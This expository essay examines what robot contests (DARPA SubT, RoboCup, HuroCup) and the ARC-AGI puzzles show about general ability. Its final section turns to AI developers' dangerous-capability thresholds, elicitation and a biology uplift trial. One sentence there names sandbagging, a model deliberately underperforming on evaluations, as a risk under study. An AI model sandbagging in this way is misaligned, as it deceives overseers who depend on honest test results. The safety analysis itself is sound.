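Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, describe the final from the perspective of CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. The team used two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots and two tracked robots that carried drones.

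In the prize run, one Spot lost contact while exploring the urban section. On its own, it climbed the stairs to a subway platform, explored it, went down another set of stairs and came out toward the tunnels. On the way it met the other Spot and picked up some of its data, which it later passed on to the supervisor. No robot at the 2015 rescue finals did anything comparable without an operator.

The team also lost most of its robots. The second Spot fell after 22 minutes. Six minutes later a tracked robot lost a track on a mine rail and then blocked the only way around a passage that one of DARPA's moving obstacles had closed. The first Spot fell at about 40 minutes. That left one working ground robot, which the supervisor partly steered manually to save time. It made contact with the fallen Spot and retrieved the data for the team's last point with 25 seconds left.

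Kottege and colleagues recorded how much the supervisor directed each robot. Grouping their categories gives the following shares of each robot's operating time.

| | First Spot | Second Spot | First tracked robot | Second tracked robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor steered | 2% | 1% | 13% | 17% |
| Supervisor chose a destination or a place for a relay | 12% | 15% | 18% | 55% |
| Supervisor chose a task or area to explore | 73% | 73% | 4% | 15% |
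| Robot chose what to explore | 14% | 11% | 66% | 13% |

The robots did most of the driving themselves, but the supervisor usually influenced where the Spots went. The supervisor also did much of the recognition. The robots sent 203 possible sightings during the hour, 174 of them false, and a team that forwarded them all would have wasted its limited reports. Kottege and colleagues cite the organizers' conclusion that the supervisors made the missions possible but were the weak link, because one person could not keep up with everything.

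The team's record of all 40 objects shows where it lost points:

- It **scored** 23.
- Its robots **never passed** nine.
- They **passed but did not detect** three.
- They **detected but the team did not score** five. The data for one arrived too late, and for the other four the supervisor had only vague readings from gas or radio sensors.

The robots' recognition software therefore missed few of the objects they passed. Reaching the objects was a bigger problem.

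### Did the scores track general ability?

The best teams found 57.5% of the objects, so nobody had found a way to make the contest easy, and better teams could still score higher. But a low score doesn't prove that a test measures the right ability, because a test can be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with rescue work.

The rankings also changed a lot. A Carnegie Mellon team called Explorer won the tunnel event. It came second at the power plant to CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Late Nights, Cool Hacks, and More Stories*. CSIRO's own team came fourth there, according to its *DARPA Subterranean Challenge Urban Circuit*. Neither Explorer nor CoSTAR finished in the top three in Louisville.

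If the events had measured one stable ability, the same teams should have stayed near the top. The rankings may have changed because success in a mine depends partly on skills that matter less in a building, in which case a single event would have misled the public about the winner's general ability. But the teams also had 19 months between the second event and the final, and the two finalists that scored 23 points both had new robots. CERBERUS had a newer model of its walking robot, and CSIRO had added the Spots. Chance also played a part. According to Kottege and colleagues, CSIRO was one minute, one centimeter or one extra report away from first place.

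Other measures of exploration would have produced other winners. CSIRO's robots made the map with the highest accuracy and the greatest coverage. *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) claims that team Explorer explored the most sectors. The object count may have ranked the entrants wrongly for a rescue team that mostly needs a map.

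At least one team did much better in simulation than with real robots. Coordinated Robotics won the virtual cave event, according to The Robot Report, but DARPA lists it with zero points in the real tunnels a year earlier. The team was self-funded, and good exploration software can't make up for robots that break down or lose their radio link. This is one reason to be careful about replacing expensive physical courses with virtual ones.

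Some of the best evidence of transfer comes from a part of CSIRO's software that planned routes through narrow gaps. At most of the team's practice sites, the tracked robots had used it only for doorways. In Louisville, the course had so many narrow tunnels that they used it for 21% of the run, far more than the team expected. Although engineers had prepared it for a different kind of obstacle, it got the robots slowly through places that would otherwise have been impassable.

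Later use is further evidence. PerceptOR's software became LAGR's baseline, and engineers later moved LAGR's best camera software onto Crusher, a much more capable off-road vehicle. It still worked there, so it wasn't tuned only to the small standard robot. For RACER, a more recent off-road program, DARPA again supplied the vehicles so teams could concentrate on software. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that DARPA was preparing to hand the results to the military and private companies, and that firms such as Field AI and Overland AI had grown out of the research.

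Later use is limited evidence, because DARPA paid for each of these programs and had an interest in reusing its own work. Sales to customers with no connection to DARPA would be stronger evidence.

### What teams could still learn

Teams can prepare for the kind of course they will face even when its particular corners and obstacles are hidden. The teams in the Subterranean Challenge knew which types of object to look for. CSIRO trained its recognition software on more than 30,000 images from 12 locations, 21,000 of them with the objects marked. It also built a practice tunnel out of shade cloth, over 300 meters long with stairs and raised floors inside, and tested every week there and elsewhere on its site.

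Most of this preparation is reasonable for rescue work, since rescuers know they are looking for people and know mines have rails. But the final was weak evidence that the robots could find something they had not trained on. DARPA could have tested that by adding a few new objects on the day, as Amazon's organizers did in 2017.

Teams also learned more about the course each time they used it. DARPA reconfigured it between the two preliminary runs in Louisville, but in both runs one of CSIRO's Spots fell on the train tracks within about ten minutes. For the prize run, the supervisor gave a low priority to the area leading to the tracks. The Spot in that section then avoided the mistake, but only because a person had learned where the danger was. The first preliminary run is therefore better evidence than the prize run of how robots cope with an unfamiliar place, although it counted for less.

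LAGR had a milder version of the problem. About 70% of the tests its organizers described took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, so teams could learn what the woods and grass there looked like even though each course was new. Private question sets for AI models also become less useful as developers see more results from them.

### Money, trials and attention

In a companion program to LAGR, teams wrote software for a small four-legged robot that walked over boards shaped like rough ground. DARPA held back each new board until after its first test so that nobody could write a script for crossing it. The boards were expensive, and when the testers did not have a new one, they turned or tilted an old one. This was a cheap way to make memorized steps fail, and organizers with small budgets could copy it.

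Tranzatto and colleagues put the cost of the Subterranean Challenge at $82 million. The final's prizes accounted for only $5 million of that. Despite the spending, each team with real robots had only one scored hour in the final, compared with 296 runs in PerceptOR. One hour on a difficult course is a good test of whether a team can cope with surprises, but it can't show which of two teams that both scored 23 is better.

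LAGR was cheaper, at $2 million to $3 million per team over three years. Its teams didn't have to ship vehicles around the country or employ anyone to maintain them, and the government could test whenever it liked. But some teams found that the monthly schedule distracted them from longer-term work and would have preferred more time between tests.

Standard vehicles also rule out progress in hardware. The legged robots that climbed stairs in Louisville could not have entered a contest that required a wheeled cart. DARPA wanted to improve mobility underground, among other abilities, so letting teams choose their robots was sensible. But the results then reflected a team's machines and budget as well as its software.

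Hidden courses and standard robots are also less exciting to watch. LAGR's robots were small and slow, and its main result was a ratio. Scientific American described DARPA's vehicle races as "sportier and better-publicized". Sebastian Thrun's Stanford group, one of LAGR's original eight teams, left after the first phase to concentrate on the races.

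## One machine for many events, and rules that change

A hidden course stops teams from preparing for particular bends and obstacles, but they still know what kind of task is coming. Organizers can also make narrow engineering less rewarding by requiring one machine to do many different things, or by changing the task once teams have fitted their machines to it.

### Kickers, sensors and a line two millimeters too wide

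*Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) reviewed almost 20 years of contests and argued that detailed rules push teams away from the flexible methods that contests are meant to encourage. Soccer organizers need detailed rules to keep play fair, because bigger feet make a robot more stable and a camera on the foot makes it easier to line up a kick. But teams then look for anything the rules don't cover.

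Anderson and colleagues took their main example from the small-size league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer contest that began in 1997. Winning depended heavily on fast wheels that could drive in any direction, a kicker that could shoot the ball very fast from anywhere on the field, and a bar that brushed the ball to keep it moving with the robot. These devices were easier to build than good AI, and human players have nothing like them. Anderson and colleagues doubted that the organizers would ever ban them, because teams that had invested in the devices helped write the rules, and fast games drew the crowds that helped pay for the event.

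RoboCup's rescue league also had a scoring problem. In 2005 a team could multiply its points without finding more victims, by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. A human operator could spot the victim through the robot's camera, then use its heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors to report that victim again.

Robots tuned to exact rules can also be fragile. At RoboCup 1999, a team showed that the center lines were two millimeters wider than the rules specified and said its vision system could not handle the difference. One of the three researchers had to repaint the lines at two in the morning.

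Very broad tasks have the opposite problem. From 1997, contests run by AAAI, a scientific association for AI, included serving hors d'oeuvres to an audience, and registering for and taking part in a conference. No robot could do all of this, so teams demonstrated pieces of it, which made their results hard to compare.

### Eight events and one robot

Anderson and colleagues' remedy was HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots that they had helped to design. It began in 2002, and the robots were originally meant to play soccer. But teams soon developed efficient walks and kicks for the flat wooden floor, and the remaining problems, such as working out where the players were, applied equally to robots on wheels. The committee therefore switched to a series of short events.

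In 2009 there were eight. The robots, which had to work without human help, did the following:

- walked three meters forward and then backward;
- crossed an area with obstacles;
- took penalty kicks;
- carried weights over uneven steps;
- lifted a stack of CDs;
- threw a table tennis ball into a basket;
- walked a "marathon" of 42.195 meters outdoors on one battery charge;
- climbed a wall with randomly placed holds.

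The organizers added up the scores, and a team had to use the same robot throughout. This changes the value of special hardware:

**net gain = points gained in one event − points lost in the others**

Suppose a strong throwing motor adds 20 points in basketball, but its extra weight loses three points in each of the other seven events. The robot's total score falls by one point. Anderson and colleagues reported that teams rarely fitted throwing motors because the extra weight made their robots worse at lifting and running. Building and maintaining a device for one event also takes time away from the other seven.

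The Beijing robot games had no such deterrent. A robot could win medals by running alone, so small arms were no disadvantage.

Breadth can also make a pass much better evidence. In the earlier example of a known course, general systems passed 80% of the time and narrow ones 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a robot passes eight such events and its chance in each is independent of the others, then:

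**likelihood ratio = (0.8 / 0.4)⁸ = 256**

An observer who began with a 10% probability that the robot was general should now put it at about 97%. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a team with enough money to engineer for one event may have enough for all eight. If every system that passes one event, whether narrow or general, passes all eight, the ratio falls back to 2.

### How a team can bundle separate solutions

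Requiring one robot for every event limits specialized hardware more than specialized software, because a motor added for one event is extra weight in the others. Teams at HuroCup knew which event came next, so they could write eight programs and start the right one each time. The program for the weight-carrying event could rely on the color coding of the steps, and the marathon program could follow the marked line. Such a robot could manage all eight events but would have little ability to learn a ninth.

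If a team needs as long to add a ninth event as it did for each of the first eight, it has built separate solutions, whereas needing only an afternoon would show that its earlier work produced something reusable. Organizers could test this by announcing one event on the day, much as RoboCup@Home gives robots commands generated on the spot. HuroCup went partway by leaving measurements and colors loosely specified, so that teams could not tune their software to exact values.

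Adding up scores also hides gaps, as it did with partial points for household chores. A robot that scores 80 in five events and zero in three has the same total as one that scores 50 in all eight.

The evidence for HuroCup's design is moderate at best, because it comes from organizers describing their own contest. They pointed out that their robots were still plain humanoids with two legs, two arms and a camera, while teams in RoboCup's small-size league had developed kickers and even special rubber for their wheels. This is good evidence that the rule discouraged special hardware, but it does little to show that HuroCup robots would have outperformed specialists at a task new to both.

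### Moving toward human soccer

RoboCup's long-term goal is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. As robots improve, the organizers make the rules harder by bringing them closer to FIFA's rules for human soccer. HuroCup's organizers also revise their events. Each of these changes took away something teams had relied on.

| Contest | Change | What teams could no longer rely on |
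|---|---|---|
| RoboCup soccer, various leagues | Removed the walls around the field | A barrier that kept robots on the field |
| RoboCup soccer, various leagues | Removed special markers | An easy way for a robot to find its position |
| RoboCup humanoids, 2005 | Added games of two against two | Preparing only for simple exercises such as penalty kicks |
| RoboCup rescue, simplest arena | Replaced flat floors with angled panels | Driving on a flat surface |
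| HuroCup obstacle run, after 2004 | Added holes and gates | Infrared distance sensors |
| HuroCup weight carrying, 2009 | Made robots pick up the bar | Starting with the bar in hand |

The infrared sensors are the best-documented case. In 2004 about half the HuroCup teams used them to detect the walls in the obstacle run. The organizers thought such specialized hardware should be illegal, but instead of banning it they added holes and gates, which the sensors could not easily detect. Fewer teams then used the sensors, and few complained when the organizers banned them in 2009.

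The rescue league's new floor was less successful. According to Anderson and colleagues, it encouraged teams to develop ways of crossing that exact type of angled panel rather than rough ground in general. The rescue organizers had mostly replaced one predictable surface with another, while HuroCup had added different kinds of obstacles.

### Behnke's case for contests

Sven Behnke, a roboticist at the University of Freiburg who wrote the rules for RoboCup's humanoid league, was much more positive. His 2006 paper, *Robot Competitions Ideal Benchmarks for Robotics Research*, compares contests with the usual alternative, in which researchers choose their own tasks and test their robots in their own laboratories. Nobody can compare results from such tests. A video of a robot succeeding once doesn't show that it always works, or that it works under slightly less controlled conditions. A contest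 requires everyone to do the same task in an unfamiliar place at a fixed time.

This is a strong argument against laboratory demonstrations, and Tesla's 2016 video illustrates it well. But a contest can be better than a demonstration and still reward narrow engineering.

Behnke also argued that soccer becomes harder every year without any change in the rules, because the opponents improve. A trick that wins one year may fail the next, once rivals learn to counter it. He added that methods such as team play started in the simulated leagues and later spread to real robots, which suggests that what teams learned in one league was useful outside it.

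His third piece of evidence is weaker. Team Osaka won the award for best humanoid three years in a row, which Behnke took as a sign that RoboCup measures performance objectively despite the luck in any soccer game. The streak suggests that luck was not decisive, but a team with the best specialized robot could also win every year.

Behnke and his critics agreed that organizers must keep changing the rules, and differed mainly on how well the changes were working. Behnke could point to the humanoid league, which allowed only walking and running on two legs, while Anderson and colleagues could point to the kickers. Behnke also wanted separate tests of robots' components, because a match doesn't show whether a robot lost through bad vision, bad decisions or a faulty motor.

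Even if the rules of robot soccer came to match FIFA's laws exactly, soccer would still be a narrow test. Field lines help a robot find its position and team uniforms help it recognize other players, which would be harder in most places. A robot team that beat the world champions would have shown extraordinary balance, speed and coordination, but the win would be little evidence that the robots could do other tasks, such as cooking.

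### Puzzles with hidden rules

The ARC Prize combines breadth, secrecy and renewal in a software contest. It grew out of work by François Chollet, who defined general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure that ability.

Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for any particular one. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects and counting, which children usually grasp before age four.

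The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public puzzles for practice and two hidden sets of 120. The organizers use one hidden set for the leaderboard during the contest and to test commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks. The other is fully private and determines the final ranking. The separate final set matters because teams can submit many times and keep whatever scores best on the leaderboard. The 2026 contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams.

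The contest also limits computing. Entries run offline on fixed hardware, and for ARC-AGI-2 they get four graphics processors for 12 hours (Frieder 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). If an entry has to solve both hidden sets in that time, it has three minutes per puzzle. Without a limit, a team could compensate for a poor method by searching through vast numbers of possible rules. For the same reason, ARC Prize also plots commercial models' scores against cost (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*).

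### How the first two versions fell

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. The best score under the contest's limits rose to 55.5% in 2024. The leading entries used test-time training, in which software briefly retrains a model on each new puzzle's example grids, so the model adapts without a person working on that puzzle. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, achieved what ARC Prize called a breakthrough score.

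ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with more complex rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training, but the winning entry of 2025 solved only 24.03%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Its builders had generated large numbers of practice puzzles to prepare it for the format, much as a team might practice on desert roads before a desert race with a secret route.

Outside the contest, spending more money could raise the score. The company Poetiq added software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues noted that such additions were still specific to one type of problem.

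On December 4, 2026, the organizers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles within the contest's limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. With 120 puzzles, luck could explain a difference of a few points between teams, but the rise from 24% is too large to be luck.

Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, is an example of such an entry. Several agents separately write and test small programs that turn the example input grids into their output grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Frieder also had to compress a large open model to fit the hardware. He attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

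Teams can bundle methods in this contest too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined their own program, which uses no neural networks, with the 2025 winner's neural program and scored 31.53%. Unlike the programs in a bundle of eight for HuroCup, both of these programs had to work out rules their builders had never seen.

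### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with simple games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organizers' description of the test, reports that people could solve every game but leading models scored below 1% at release. The Decoder reported at the time that the first two versions were effectively saturated.

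The drop from near the top to almost nothing was partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember, so it doesn't necessarily mean that success on the earlier puzzles hardly transferred. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

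OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but the organizers' tests of later models support it. To compare companies on equal terms, the organizers use a standard harness that lets a model carry notes forward. They also report results with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's own reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
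| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%. The adapter scores are probably the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The adapter lets a model retain its own reasoning, which is useful for almost any long task, so it is not narrowly engineered for these games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. Scores on the third version of ARC-AGI went from below 1% to 99.9% in just over five months, while scores on the first version had taken five years to pass 20%.

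Entries that ran under the contest's computing limits scored lower. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### What the makers concluded

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI reasoning systems had made genuine progress and could adapt to new problems to some degree. But they thought the models reasoned well only in areas their training data covered, a limit that applies less to humans. This creates a subtler form of overfitting, in which a model can benefit from having seen a lot of material about a type of puzzle, even if every test puzzle is secret.

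They also judged that high accuracy on the first two versions was now mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still required new scientific ideas. The first judgment held up well. The second looks doubtful for these puzzles, since four teams passed 85% on limited hardware within the year and Frieder describes his own result as an accumulation of design, training and engineering choices.

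By December the organizers were more impressed. Faisal reports that they compared the skills needed for ARC-AGI-3, such as setting goals and exploring, with those behind recent AI proofs in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Success in such a different field is better evidence of generality than another puzzle score, though it still provides little evidence of physical skills.

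ARC Prize, which organizes the series, does not treat a pass as proof of general intelligence. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human can. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Each version is therefore useful for finding abilities that AI still lacks, but none can certify that AI has them all. Critics can reasonably complain that a test with "AGI" in its name invites the public to expect that passing it will mean AGI has arrived.

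Renewing a challenge also makes progress harder to track, because 70% on one version can't be compared with 70% on another. Testing new systems on the old tasks as well can reduce this problem, as the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners did with their next model.

### A checklist for reading a pass

The contests suggest six questions to ask about a milestone, with different amounts of evidence behind them.

1. **What did the builders know beforehand?** A pass means more if the course, objects or tasks were new. The evidence is strong, because researchers have changed the test and watched the same software fail, as with the MIT-Princeton team's recognition software.
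2. **Who ran the test?** An independent organizer should choose the time, place and conditions. The evidence is moderate. LAGR's government-run trials were far more informative than Tesla's video, but they differed in many other ways. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that the setup can change a score greatly, and that a neutral setup can also underrate a system.
3. **Who or what did the work?** Organizers should record human help, maps and special tools. There is good evidence that scores alone conceal this, since independent observers at the 2015 rescue finals found little correlation between autonomy and success. There is less evidence on which penalties work.
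4. **How many attempts did it take?** The case for publishing every attempt is strong and mostly arithmetic. RoCKIn, a European contest for household and industrial robots, ranked teams by their average over several runs instead of their best. Lima (2017), in *The RoCKIn Project*, says this rewarded consistency, but acknowledges that repeating the same conditions may not fully test how robots handle surprises.
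5. **How broad was the task set?** Breadth raises the cost of special hardware, as at HuroCup, but teams can still bundle software. The evidence that breadth alone produces general ability is weak. It is more convincing when some of the tasks are also secret.
6. **Did the organizers renew it?** The evidence is moderate. New obstacles made HuroCup's infrared sensors less useful, but the rescue league's new floor led to new specialized solutions. Renewal works best when it adds variety, and the ARC results suggest that it may now have to happen within months.

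## Dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help amateurs make a biological weapon, at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards must apply. Unlike a team that passes a robot contest, a developer whose model passes a dangerous-capability test wins no prize and must instead protect people from the model. Nobody can safely test such abilities directly, so developers use substitutes such as virology questions and simulated break-ins. A model may pass these without being dangerous, much as the robot car Stanley crossed the desert without being able to drive in traffic. It may also fail them and still be dangerous. People could die if a safety test misses a dangerous model, which makes this error more serious than a contest failing a capable robot, whose team only loses a medal.

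### Three companies' frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of 12 AI companies. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each link a threat to a level of ability, use tests to judge whether a model has reached that level, and set out what the company will do if it has.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
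|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical, in three risk areas | Critical capability levels |
| Tests | None fixed in advance | Not described in detail | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |
| After a pass | Stronger safeguards and a published risk analysis | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | An internal body must approve a safety case before broad release |

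Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it gives people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with known kinds of weapons. It reaches the other if it can replace the few experts a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could plausibly carry out sabotage.

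The last threshold covers automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace would fit in two such multiplications, for a factor of 81.

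Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It argues whether a model has done so in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy made a firmer commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

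OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. OpenAI had to work out many of those responses in August 2026, when it seemed a model might have reached that level.

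Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on what the company calls early-warning evaluations, which should detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards in advance. The latest version added another set of levels to track in certain areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the update an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

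That criticism applies to some extent to all three companies, which set their own thresholds, choose the tests and grade the results. In DARPA's LAGR program, by contrast, government staff chose the courses and ran the robots.

### Narrow ability can be enough

People who set dangerous-capability thresholds want to know whether a model makes serious harm possible, whereas contest spectators wanted to know whether a robot's ability was general. A narrow ability may be enough to make such harm possible. For example, a program that could break into only one widely used operating system would do badly on a broad test of hacking but could still cause enormous damage.

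Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the model probably did not have general intelligence, but he called the question a red herring because AI can do harm without it.

Tests for dangerous capabilities will underestimate the threat if they leave out preparation and human help, because a determined misuser would use both. Such a person could study the target, write tools for the model and, with a copy of its weights, train it further on similar tasks. Misuse also ordinarily involves a human working closely with the model. In robot contests, the same kinds of help gave observers reason to discount the results as evidence of general ability. Maps, rehearsals and special tools made the robots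 look more generally capable than they were, and human operators made the rescue robots of 2015 look more autonomous than they were.

They should include only what the misuser could manage, though. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, while its threshold for known weapons assumes individuals or groups with basic training. If a company's own engineers need three months to get a dangerous result out of a model, that is relevant to the well-funded team but much less relevant to people with basic training. The data, time and skill needed to adapt a system decide whether a household robot is practical. Here they provide some protection, because fewer people can do a harmful task that takes more of them.

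The consequences of failure also matter. An attacker who can fail unnoticed can keep trying, and each attempt raises the chance of at least one success. But a failed laboratory experiment may waste weeks, and a failed break-in may alert the target.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance on a test. Contest teams made this effort readily because they wanted the prize. A developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities has mixed motives, because a high score means paying for safeguards and perhaps delaying a release, but can also bring publicity. Marcus quoted a skeptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden."

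In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. The company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, but a contest team would very likely have used both techniques. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing.

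The software around a model can matter as much as these techniques. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with the organizers' standard software than when it could keep its own reasoning between moves. Contest organizers can defend the lower score as a fair basis for comparing companies, but the higher score is the relevant one for a danger threshold, because someone misusing the model would pick whatever setup worked best. METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the 12 policies it compared.

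A model might also intentionally underperform on its own, a problem that organizers of a desert robot race did not face. OpenAI lists this behavior, called sandbagging, among the risks it is developing tests for.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

Biology has the clearest comparison between a substitute test and something closer to the real task. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) cites an early 2025 result in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A person with that score would probably be good in a laboratory, but o3's score did not show whether a novice could do laboratory work with the model's help.

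The research organization Active Site tested this in a randomized trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together modeled the work of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

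So few participants finished that the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17 smaller steps. If these were independent coin flips, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 7,000 trials. But the same people attempted all the steps, and someone good at one is likely to be good at others, so the trend is much weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

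Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a different result for work done at a computer. Novices with AI help beat novices with only the internet, and even beat experts, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. The difference between the two studies suggests that in 2025 the main obstacle for novices was the physical work, which a virology benchmark doesn't test.

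The trial therefore counts against treating the benchmark score as proof that novices had become dangerous, but it does little to show that AI was safe in biology generally. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial, argues that help for experts is a greater concern and will come first, so studies should recruit people who resemble realistic attackers. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and newer models had overtaken them by the time the results came out in February 2026. Companies can't run an eight-week laboratory study before every release, though they can ask a new model virology questions in an afternoon.

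### False alarms and missed dangers

A test result and the real danger can combine in four ways:

| | Model has the dangerous ability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | Correct alarm: the developer adds safeguards it needs | False alarm: the developer pays for safeguards it doesn't need, which also hinder legitimate users |
| **Fails, or nobody set a test** | Missed danger: people use the model with too little protection | Correct all-clear |

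The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, a developer should add safeguards when:

**P(danger) > F / (F + M)**

M is hard to estimate, but forecasters have tried to estimate part of it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their expectations if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

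Suppose such an outbreak has a 1% chance each year and would do $1 trillion of damage. Doubling the chance adds $10 billion a year in expected damage. If safeguards that would prevent this increase cost $500 million a year, a missed danger is about 20 times as expensive as a false alarm. The developer should then use the safeguards if the probability of danger is above about 5%. Only the doubling comes from the forecasters, and the other figures are invented.

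Now suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and two possible tests with the same pass rates as the two desert courses in the earlier example. The easy test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of harmless ones. The hard test catches 60% and flags only 2%. With the cost of a false alarm as the unit, the mistakes add up as follows:

| Policy | Missed dangers | False alarms | Cost if M = 20 | Cost if M = 50 |
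|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 20 | 360 | 760 | 1,360 |
| Hard test | 40 | 18 | 818 | 2,018 |
| Safeguards on every model | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| No safeguards | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The hard test was far better for identifying general competence, because passing it was much stronger evidence of competence. For preventing harm, the easy test does slightly better if missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because it misses half as many dangerous models. The two tests do equally well when a miss is about 17 times as bad, and the hard test does better below that.

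At a ratio of 50, safeguards are justified for any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Even a model that fails the easy test has a 3.6% chance, so the developer minimizes expected loss by safeguarding every model rather than relying on either test.

### Mythos and hacking

The argument over Mythos was partly about which of these four categories it belonged in. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software before others had similar tools. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

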